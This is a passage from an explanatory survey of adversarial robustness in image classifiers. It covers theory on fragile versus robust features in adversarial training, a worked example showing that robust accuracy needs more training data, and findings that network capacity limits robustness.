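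In attack-based training, the attacker may change each patch by up to 1.2. Once the network relies on the fragile feature, the attack can cancel that feature completely, and the network stops learning it. The attack can only reduce the robust feature from 2 to 0.8, whose cube is about 0.5, so the network keeps learning it slowly. In the simulation, the network had perfect clean accuracy and no robust accuracy until the change came after about 150 passes through the data. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, Li and Li also found that networks learned mainly fragile features in ordinary training and that attack-based training suppressed those features.

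The proof covers one-step attacks on a two-layer network, and Li and Li leave deeper networks and PGD to future work. In practice, a network trained on one-step attacks can suddenly lose all its robustness, so the proof omits something important about real networks. Earlier theory studied linear classifiers for Gaussian clusters. In some of those settings, ordinary training also finds the robust solution, so that theory cannot explain why ordinary networks fail. Li and Li's model avoids this problem.

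*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns each task from labelled examples in its input. The paper proves that training the last layer on attacks produces the best possible robust classifier for Gaussian mixtures. As in logistic regression, the norm of the classifier appears inside the loss.

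### The data and capacity that robustness needs

Even a well-chosen method can fail if it has too few training images. Suppose each image has 10,000 inputs and is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, multiplied by the label, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5 at every input. The classifier's weights are the average of the training images, each multiplied by its label. Very strong $L_2$ decay would produce weights in the same direction. The attacker may change each input by 0.25.

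| Training images | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | about 50% |
| 2 | below 0.0001% | about 7% |
| 4 | practically zero | about 0.03% |

With one training image, most of each weight is noise. This noise largely cancels over the 10,000 inputs in the clean score, but it doesn't cancel under attack, because the attacker gains from the absolute size of every weight. A classifier built from the true pattern would make practically no errors under this attack, so the shortage of data causes the failure.

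Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2018. They modelled each image as a pattern plus Gaussian noise and showed that one training image can be enough for clean accuracy, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows with the number of pixels, whatever the learning method. Real images don't fit this model, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many a real dataset needs. But it is consistent with the later gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from training on generated images.

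Network size also limits robustness. Lee and Chung studied the CIFAR-10 training images that small networks fail to learn robustly. When they reconstructed pictures from the internal representations of a ResNet-18, images that it had learned robustly stayed recognisable, while the others became distorted shapes or noise. Larger networks learned many of the images that small networks had failed to learn, so Lee and Chung attribute most of these failures to limited network capacity rather than corrupted data.
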